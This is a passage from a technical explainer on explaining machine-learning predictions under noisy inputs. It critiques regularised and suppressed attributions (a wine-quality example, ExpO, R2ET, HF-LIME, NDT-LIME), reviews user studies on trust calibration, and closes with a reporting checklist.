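where the sum runs over the training wines, y is a wine's true quality score, ℒ is the prediction error and ω(x) is the list of attributions. Training by gradient descent requires the derivatives of the attributions with respect to the network's parameters. LIME doesn't provide them, and running it on every wine at every step would be very slow, so they use integrated gradients instead.

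Suppose, for example, that the true outcome is exactly 3x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The predictor learned from exact readings, but the x₁ readings it now receives contain noise with σ = 1. Retraining with λ = 1 and the loss averaged over the training data halves the slope on x₁, from 3 to 1.5.

| Approach | Predictor's slope on x₁ | Weight shown | R² of the explanation | Mean squared prediction error, exact readings | Mean squared prediction error, noisy readings |
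|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original predictor, ordinary surrogate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Original predictor, noise penalty | 3 | 1.5 | 0.775 | 0 | 9 |
| Retrained predictor, ordinary surrogate | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

Retraining keeps the explanation exact but makes predictions worse on noise-free readings. It also halves the prediction error on noisy readings. Retraining can therefore improve the decisions as well as the explanations when a predictor learned from good measurements and now receives noisy ones.

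The last two rows show the same weight, although only the last one describes the predictor in use. Wang and colleagues found a similar resemblance in the wine data, where explanations from the regularised surrogate and the regularised network were at least five times closer to each other than either was to the ordinary explanations. They conclude that the regularised surrogate can be as faithful as the regularised network's explanations. But if the surrogate's bars match those of a retrained network, they describe that network rather than the one that scored the wine.

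In their simulation, the regularised network did better than the regularised surrogate on expected faithfulness distance. The gap at the recorded input was also much smaller for integrated gradients than for LIME. This is unsurprising, because the attributions from integrated gradients sum by design to the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at the baseline. A small gap at the input does not show that the attributions describe the network's behaviour around it.

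The penalty has two weaknesses. First, it can miss sensitivity near the baseline, because integrated gradients normally multiply an average slope by the feature's distance from the baseline. If the baseline is the average wine, a wine with average alcohol adds nothing to the alcohol penalty, even if its score is very sensitive to the alcohol reading. In the linear example, the other training wines make up for this, but a nonlinear network could remain sensitive there. Second, the loss uses each training wine's own σ, but the trained network receives only the readings. It therefore discounts alcohol by the same amount whether or not the instrument is precise, whereas a penalised surrogate can use the σ of the instrument that took the reading.

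#### ExpO and self-explaining networks

Plumb and colleagues introduced Explanation-based Optimization (ExpO), which trains a predictor to be easy to explain by adding a penalty to the training loss for poor neighbourhood fidelity or unstable explanations. The fidelity penalty is differentiable and requires no domain knowledge, and its strength determines how much accuracy the developer gives up for better explanations. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) reports that explanation fidelity improved by at least 25% on several public datasets and a medical classification task, and that stability on handwritten digits improved by orders of magnitude.

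ExpO's fidelity penalty makes the weights change less between readings, but it doesn't make them smaller. The predictor 3x₁ + x₂ is linear and incurs no penalty, so a noisy x₁ would disturb its attributions as much as before. The penalty also reduces accuracy where the true relationship is curved. If wine quality peaks at 14% alcohol, with a slope of 2 below that level and −2 above it, a network that is linear from 13% to 15% must be off by at least one point somewhere in that range.

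A self-explaining network builds the explanation into the predictor. As Subhash and colleagues describe it, the network has a linear form, but neural networks compute its coefficients from the input. In the simplest version, the output is θ(x)·x, where θ(x) is the list of coefficients, so the attributions add up to the output at every input.

This does not make the coefficients equal to the slopes. For example, f(x) = x² fits the form with θ(x) = x, so at x = 1 the coefficient is 1 but the slope is 2. The two agree only where θ changes slowly, so a developer should penalise changes in θ during training. Users should still hold the coefficients fixed and check R² on neighbours, as they would for a LIME surrogate.

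#### Protecting the ranking

Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, train a network so that its most important features stay the same. They argue that distance is a poor guide to what people notice, and give an example in which the explanation closer to the original shares only 67% of its top three features, while a more distant one shares all three. Their method, R2ET, minimises

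ℒ − a · Σ (I_i − I_j) + b‖H‖

where I_i is the slope of the predicted class's probability for feature i. The sum runs over all pairs made up of one feature from the top k and one from outside it. H is the matrix of second derivatives, and a and b set the strength of the two terms. The first term widens the gap between the top features and the rest, and the second slows the rate at which the slopes change.

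Together they make it harder for a small change in the input to reorder the features. If two slopes differ by 2, and that difference changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, no input change shorter than 0.5 can swap their order. R2ET needs two extra backward passes (the computations that give derivatives) per training example, whereas adversarial training often takes 40 search steps. Chen (2023) reports in *Robust Ranking Explanations* that R2ET made explanations more robust to attacks while retaining accuracy.

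Those attacks are deliberate changes, not measurement errors, and R2ET does not account for σ. If alcohol is among the top features, the first term rewards a steeper slope on alcohol, which makes the ranking safer but the attribution more uncertain. For a badly measured feature, a developer could set a to zero, leaving only the curvature penalty, and add a noise penalty on the slopes.

### When retraining is not an option

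Retraining requires access to the training process, which the developers of an explanation may not have if someone else built the predictor. It also can't help to explain a past decision, because the reasons for a wine's score lie in the network that scored it. R2ET and the regularisation used on the wine network both need derivatives, so neither can be used to train a random forest.

Someone who controls the decision but not the training can smooth the predictor's outputs, as Jobson did, and base the decision itself on the smoothed outputs. An explanation of the smoothed predictor is then faithful to the decision. But smoothing has no effect on a linear predictor, so it cannot reduce the influence of a noisy feature the way the regularised network does.

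### Surrogates that are not linear

A more flexible surrogate can follow the predictor's changing slopes, which should improve fidelity without changing the predictor. Whether it also improves stability depends on the definition of stability, which differs between two recent studies.

HF-LIME, from *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, replaces the linear surrogate with a piecewise linear one built from hinge functions, each of which is zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other. It also samples neighbours directly from the region of interest. Across five datasets, its root-mean-square error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, which uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate. LEMON's error was itself 47% lower than LIME's. The comparison with LEMON is the fairer test of the surrogate because the sampling is the same. LIME's error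 also reached 0.985 for one network's predicted probabilities of breast cancer, where predicting 0.5 every time would have kept the error at or below 0.5. On that test, LEMON's linear surrogate had a lower error (0.228) than HF-LIME (0.287).

The study calls HF-LIME more stable because its error varies less from input to input. This shows that its fidelity is more consistent, but it doesn't measure how much an explanation changes when a reading changes. The gain also came partly from the sampling. For a random forest on wine data, the standard deviation of the error was 0.077 for LIME and 0.008 for both LEMON and HF-LIME.

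HF-LIME's explanations can also lose information that the surrogate captured, because the method combines the coefficients of all hinge functions involving a feature into one number. The score that peaks at 14% alcohol needs two hinges, one for each side of the peak. Both have a coefficient of −2 because the score falls in both directions. Adding them gives −4, which is not the slope on either side.

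NDT-LIME, from *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a decision tree whose splits are gradual instead of abrupt. The study compared it with linear LIME on eight datasets, with a neural network as the predictor. Fidelity is R², and stability and regularity are average cosine similarities between explanations. Stability compares explanations from repeated runs on one input, so it reflects sampling variance. Regularity compares an input's explanation with those of its two nearest neighbours in the data. Each cell gives the linear surrogate's score first and the tree's second.

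| Dataset | Fidelity | Stability between runs | Regularity between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527, 0.785 | 0.997, 0.991 | 0.812, 0.915 |
| Iris | 0.554, 0.860 | 0.994, 0.943 | 0.743, 0.820 |
| Wine | 0.321, 0.518 | 0.999, 0.998 | 0.830, 0.910 |
| Digits | 0.243, 0.577 | 0.980, 0.816 | 0.654, 0.563 |
| Forest cover | 0.362, 0.632 | 0.984, 0.931 | 0.890, 0.849 |
| California housing | 0.297, 0.960 | 0.999, 0.973 | 0.834, 0.794 |
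| Diabetes | 0.886, 0.920 | 0.999, 0.998 | 0.956, 0.978 |
| Ames housing | 0.865, 0.713 | 0.998, 0.990 | 0.976, 0.893 |

The tree was more faithful than the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets, but less stable between runs on all eight. With the tree, regularity, the score closest to stability under input noise, rose on four datasets and fell on four. On California housing, the linear surrogate's explanations were more alike than the tree's, but they missed most of the network's behaviour (R² of 0.297). Regularity is an imperfect measure of stability under input noise, because two houses in a dataset may differ by far more than a measurement error and because the score also includes sampling variance.

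The NDT-LIME study also proves that the slopes of its surrogate change continuously with the input, but only within one fitted surrogate. When a reading changes, LIME fits a new surrogate, and the proof doesn't limit how much the new surrogate differs from the old one.

A flexible surrogate can avoid the conflict at the start of this section if the user shows its shape instead of a single number. The inequality applies to one weight per feature, but a curve covering all the plausible readings can be accurate at each of them and stay the same when the reading changes. When the reading moves from 13.9% to 14.1%, the weight on alcohol flips from +2 to −2, but the inspector would see the same curve both times, with the score rising to a peak at 14% and then falling.

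## Presenting a regularised explanation to the people who use it

The inspector in the wine example sees only a score and a row of bars, not λ or R², so the value of suppression depends partly on how people interpret the shorter bars. Wang and colleagues studied this in interviews and an online experiment with four kinds of explanation. Their Baseline explanation displays ordinary LIME attributions, and Show adds a ± figure to each. Suppress displays the attributions from the penalised surrogate, and ShowSuppress adds ± figures to those.

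Participants played the inspector, estimating each wine's score and accepting or rejecting the wine with the help of a Smart Wine Rating System, which listed the chemical readings, the attributions and the total score. An early version showed the full spread of each attribution as a violin plot, but many people in an online pilot had trouble learning to read it. The final version showed the spread only as a ± figure.

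### What the interviewees made of it

Twelve people, nearly all university students, rated one or two wines each while thinking aloud, and tried three of the four explanations. Most understood that the attributions add up to the score and that an uncertain reading makes its attribution uncertain.

They used the ± figures very differently. Two people lowered their estimates to be safe, while another accepted borderline wines because the score "has a chance to be above 50". One became less certain of the score after seeing the ± figures, although these only break down the uncertainty already shown for the total. Another thought a low vinegar taint should raise the score, saw an attribution of −0.1 ± 1.0, and added one point to the estimate.

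Most interviewees liked suppression, but some misunderstood it. One expected it to make the wine score more accurate. Another stopped paying attention to the uncertain readings, assuming that the system had already allowed for them, although the network had not. A third was puzzled that an alcohol attribution had gone from −6.1 to −0.1 when the reading was still far from that of a good wine. This objection was fair, because alcohol was a major reason for the low score according to the ordinary explanation.

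One person found ShowSuppress more helpful than Suppress but trusted it less, perhaps rightly, because the ± figures were a reminder that the machine could be wrong.

### The online experiment

Wang and colleagues recruited participants for the experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of the 270 people who tried the survey, 147 passed a screening quiz, and the analysis covers 131. Each person judged 15 wines with each of two systems, out of five in total, one of which gave no explanation, so about 52 people used each system. The noise in alcohol and vinegar taint had a σ of half a standard deviation.

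The next table gives the main averages. Trust, confidence and helpfulness are ratings from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The last row shows the ± participants put on their own score estimates, divided by the ± the system displayed without suppression.

| Measure | Baseline | Suppress | ShowSuppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 13.9 | 13.6 (not significant) |
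| Trust in the system's score | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Confidence in own decisions | 1.22 | 1.74 | No significant change |
| Helpfulness | 1.86 | 2.26 | 2.30 |
| Participants' own uncertainty, relative to the system's | 1.21 | 0.97 | 1.06 |

Participants took 18.3 seconds per wine when the explanation showed uncertainty without suppressing it (Show), compared with 15.3 seconds with Baseline. Show did not measurably improve decisions, trust, confidence or helpfulness. Neither suppressed version took significantly longer than Baseline.

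Suppress did not bring participants' score estimates significantly closer to the true scores than Baseline did. The estimates were 0.86 points closer with Suppress than with Show, but Show had the worst estimates of the four explanations. Closeness to the true score was the measure of decision quality that Wang and colleagues registered in advance. They later added the number of correct decisions, which did improve.

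The paper is also inconsistent about some of these results. According to the text, Suppress significantly increased correct decisions and raised confidence compared with Baseline, but the summary table shows no significant difference between them on either measure. The paper also reports that participants' estimates followed the displayed score more closely with suppression, but a second analysis found no such effect. That analysis pooled the two suppressed versions and compared them with Baseline and Show combined. It did find better score estimates with suppression, which the paper's closing summary presents as an improvement over Baseline. But the comparison group included Show, whose poor results may account for much of the difference. The increase in trust is the firmest finding because it appears in the text, the table and the pooled analysis.

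### Why higher trust is not better-placed trust

Wang and colleagues used only wines for which the network's score fell on the correct side of 50, so a correct decision was always one that agreed with the network. Someone who copied the network every time would have got 15 out of 15. The experiment therefore measured how often participants agreed with the network, which was on 93% of wines with Suppress and 84% with Baseline.

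Whether that is good depends on how often the network is right. Suppose people follow it equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, and let a be the share of wines on which it is right. The gain of 1.3 correct decisions then becomes

1.3 × (2a − 1)

At a = 0.6 the gain is about a quarter of a wine out of 15. At a = 0.5 the gain disappears, and below 0.5, suppression makes decisions worse. The network could easily be wrong about many borderline wines, because the selected wines had scores about 2 points from the acceptance line on average, while the network's typical error was about 4 points.

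Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system more when it is right than when it is wrong. An experiment without wrong predictions cannot measure this, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They explain that participants would have needed feedback and many trials to learn when the system fails. They expect suppressed explanations would also produce misplaced trust when the prediction is wrong.

Several details of the design could have raised trust regardless of how good the explanation was. On each trial page with suppression, participants were asked to base their decisions on the suppressed version. They were also told in the tutorial that, after suppression, "the system depends less on uncertain readings to estimate wine score". That would be true of a retrained network, but the experiment used only the penalised surrogate.

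Suppression also reduces the displayed uncertainty by design. In the earlier alcohol example, it cuts the uncertainty in the attribution from ±2.5 to ±1.3, although neither the measurement nor the network has improved. One interviewee was more confident with suppression because the displayed uncertainty was lower.

The last row of the table suggests that this confidence was misplaced. With Suppress, participants put narrower intervals around their estimates than with Baseline, where the intervals were probably already too narrow. Their estimates still missed the true score by about 7 points on average. The system's own intervals were ±1.6 and ±3.1 on two sample screens, and they accounted only for measurement error, not for the network's other mistakes.

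Finally, people in the suppressed conditions could also see the ordinary attributions by moving the mouse over the picture. The comparison with Baseline is therefore between access to two explanations and access to one, and it provides little evidence about what would happen if users saw only the suppressed bars.

Later studies give further reasons not to treat trust ratings as evidence of good decisions. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues adjusted a model's reported probabilities to allow for how people perceive risk. People's decisions then followed the model more closely, but their reported trust in it did not change. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), higher trust was associated with more over-reliance and less under-reliance, while better objective understanding of the features was associated with better joint performance. A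 developer would learn more by asking the inspector how the network would respond to a higher alcohol reading than by asking for a trust rating.

### The case for suppression and the case for disclosure

Wang and colleagues argue for suppression because many people, including clinicians and data scientists, dislike uncertainty and try to reduce or ignore it. More ± figures may therefore only slow them down. An explanation that relies on the better readings will also look much the same if someone measures the wine again. They compare suppression to methods for combining evidence that give less weight to unreliable sources.

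Some of their results fit this view. Among participants with a low tolerance for uncertainty, average confidence was 0.64 with Baseline and 1.86 with Suppress. More tolerant participants already averaged 1.81 with Baseline. This analysis was exploratory and concerned confidence rather than accuracy.

The comparison with unreliable evidence has a weakness, though. A jury has reason to discount a doubtful witness because it is deciding the verdict, but a regularised explanation describes a prediction that the network has already made without discounting any of its inputs.

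The argument for disclosure is that a person responsible for a decision needs to know what the model relied on, even if it is uncomfortable to learn. A borderline wine with a poor alcohol reading ought to worry an inspector, who could then remeasure the alcohol. A short alcohol bar gives the inspector no prompt to do so. Several interviewees also said that Show helped them see where the uncertainty in the total score came from.

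Wang and colleagues recommend presenting the ordinary attributions as the primary explanation and the suppressed version as a supplement, both with their uncertainty. They also recommend reminding users of the difference, suppressing only moderately and considering letting users adjust the strength. This is sensible advice, but the experiment tested the opposite layout, which displayed the suppressed version and hid the ordinary one until the user moved the mouse.

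Disclosure has its own problems, because people often misread uncertainty. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, gave 16 hospital staff forecasts of care demand and staff absences. Adding a shaded band to show uncertainty lowered average confidence from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale, with no significant change in trust. Staff were almost as good as before at finding the days that needed action. But they did badly at identifying which days had the most or least certain forecasts, even though an information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. The study did not test attributions, which are probably harder to understand than forecasts.

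Experts may also follow a wrong prediction even when an uncertainty score is displayed. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with the help of a model and agreed with its incorrect predictions in 12 of 30 responses.

Other results are mixed. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) found no significant difference in satisfaction or overall trust between a visual explanation that included uncertainty and plain figures. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe what change to the input would change the output. Explanations that gave a range of values increased reliance on the model compared with no explanation, while those that gave a single value had no significant effect. The benefit of ranges disappeared when participants could not see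 key features.

The closest test of a written warning comes from Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They showed 418 people in the UK a model's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a map of the pixels that influenced it. They told one group beforehand that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change both the prediction and the explanation. They then compared participants' trust in each case with several measures of the model's performance.

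Only the group with this warning differed reliably from the group with the least information, and only on some of the measures. The cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust matched performance, while the introductory information added about 3%. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but participants never learned which predictions were correct. A warning about suppression is therefore worth including but is unlikely to be enough. Training should also include wines that the network scores wrongly, and the inspector should learn which ones they were.

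### Matching the explanation to the task

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) tested which properties of an explanation help with which tasks. It first used small decision trees as simulated users to predict the results, then ran the experiment with people. Participants treated imaginary aliens so that nobody could rely on medical knowledge.

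Every explanation was a list of feature weights. The faithful version described the model as accurately as possible at each input. The robust version gave the same weights for every input, the sparse version set many weights to zero, and a fourth version did both. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left about ten for each combination of task and explanation. Each participant studied ten examples with answers and then answered 30 questions.

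Faithful explanations were clearly best when participants had to judge whether a decision had relied on a forbidden feature. Robust explanations did best when participants had to say whether a risk score would rise or fall after one measurement changed. Results were noisier when participants had to predict the model's output, which takes more mental arithmetic. Among all participants, 7 of the 17 differences that the simulation predicted were significant. Among the better-scoring half of each group, 13 were, but selecting people by their scores makes that weaker evidence.

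The result for robust explanations is also weaker evidence for suppression than it seems. The model in that task had a steady trend with small ripples, which suits an explanation that describes only the trend. Many participants given robust explanations did well by ignoring them and working out rules from the examples. And identical weights for every input come from a very strong penalty on differences between explanations, not from the noise penalty.

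For the wine inspector, the choice of explanation might look like this:

| Question | Explanation to show |
|---|---|
| Did the network rely on alcohol, and how much? | Ordinary attributions, because suppression could make a major reason look trivial |
| How much would the score change if the alcohol reading were higher? | The ordinary weight, or a curve if the slope changes over the plausible readings |
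| How far off could the alcohol attribution be? | Ordinary attributions with their uncertainty |
| Which explanation of the original score would hold up best if someone measured the wine again? | Suppressed attributions, next to the ordinary ones |

### A reporting checklist

Anyone who publishes or displays a suppressed explanation should report the items below. The inspector's screen should show the predictor's own score, both sets of attributions with their uncertainty, and the warning. The rest can go in a technical record for auditors. Both sets of bars should use the same scale and be visible together, since users may never look at a version that appears only when they move the mouse.

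The example uses the predictor f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), with λ = 0.5, an intercept and independent neighbours. The source given for σ is made up.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input noise | σ for each feature, with its units and source | 1 for x₁, from 20 repeated measurements; 0 for x₂ |
| Penalty | λ, the sum of the closeness weights, the neighbourhood's centre and width, and whether there is an intercept | λ = 0.5; sum of 1; centred on the input, with a variance of 1 per feature; intercept included |
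| Predictor's output | The predictor's own score, not the surrogate's | 4 |
| Attributions | Both sets, with their intercepts | Ordinary: 3 and 1, intercept 0. Suppressed: 2 and 1, intercept 1 |
| Attribution uncertainty | Both sets, stating whether ± means σ or a 90% interval | Standard deviation for x₁: 3 before, 2 after |
| Fidelity | R² before and after, on fresh neighbours and on neighbours where only the noisy feature changes | 1 before and 0.90 after; 1 before and 0.89 after |
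| Warning | A statement that the predictor is unchanged, with a number | "Suppression changed this explanation, not the model. If x₁ rises by 1, the model's output still rises by 3, not 2." |
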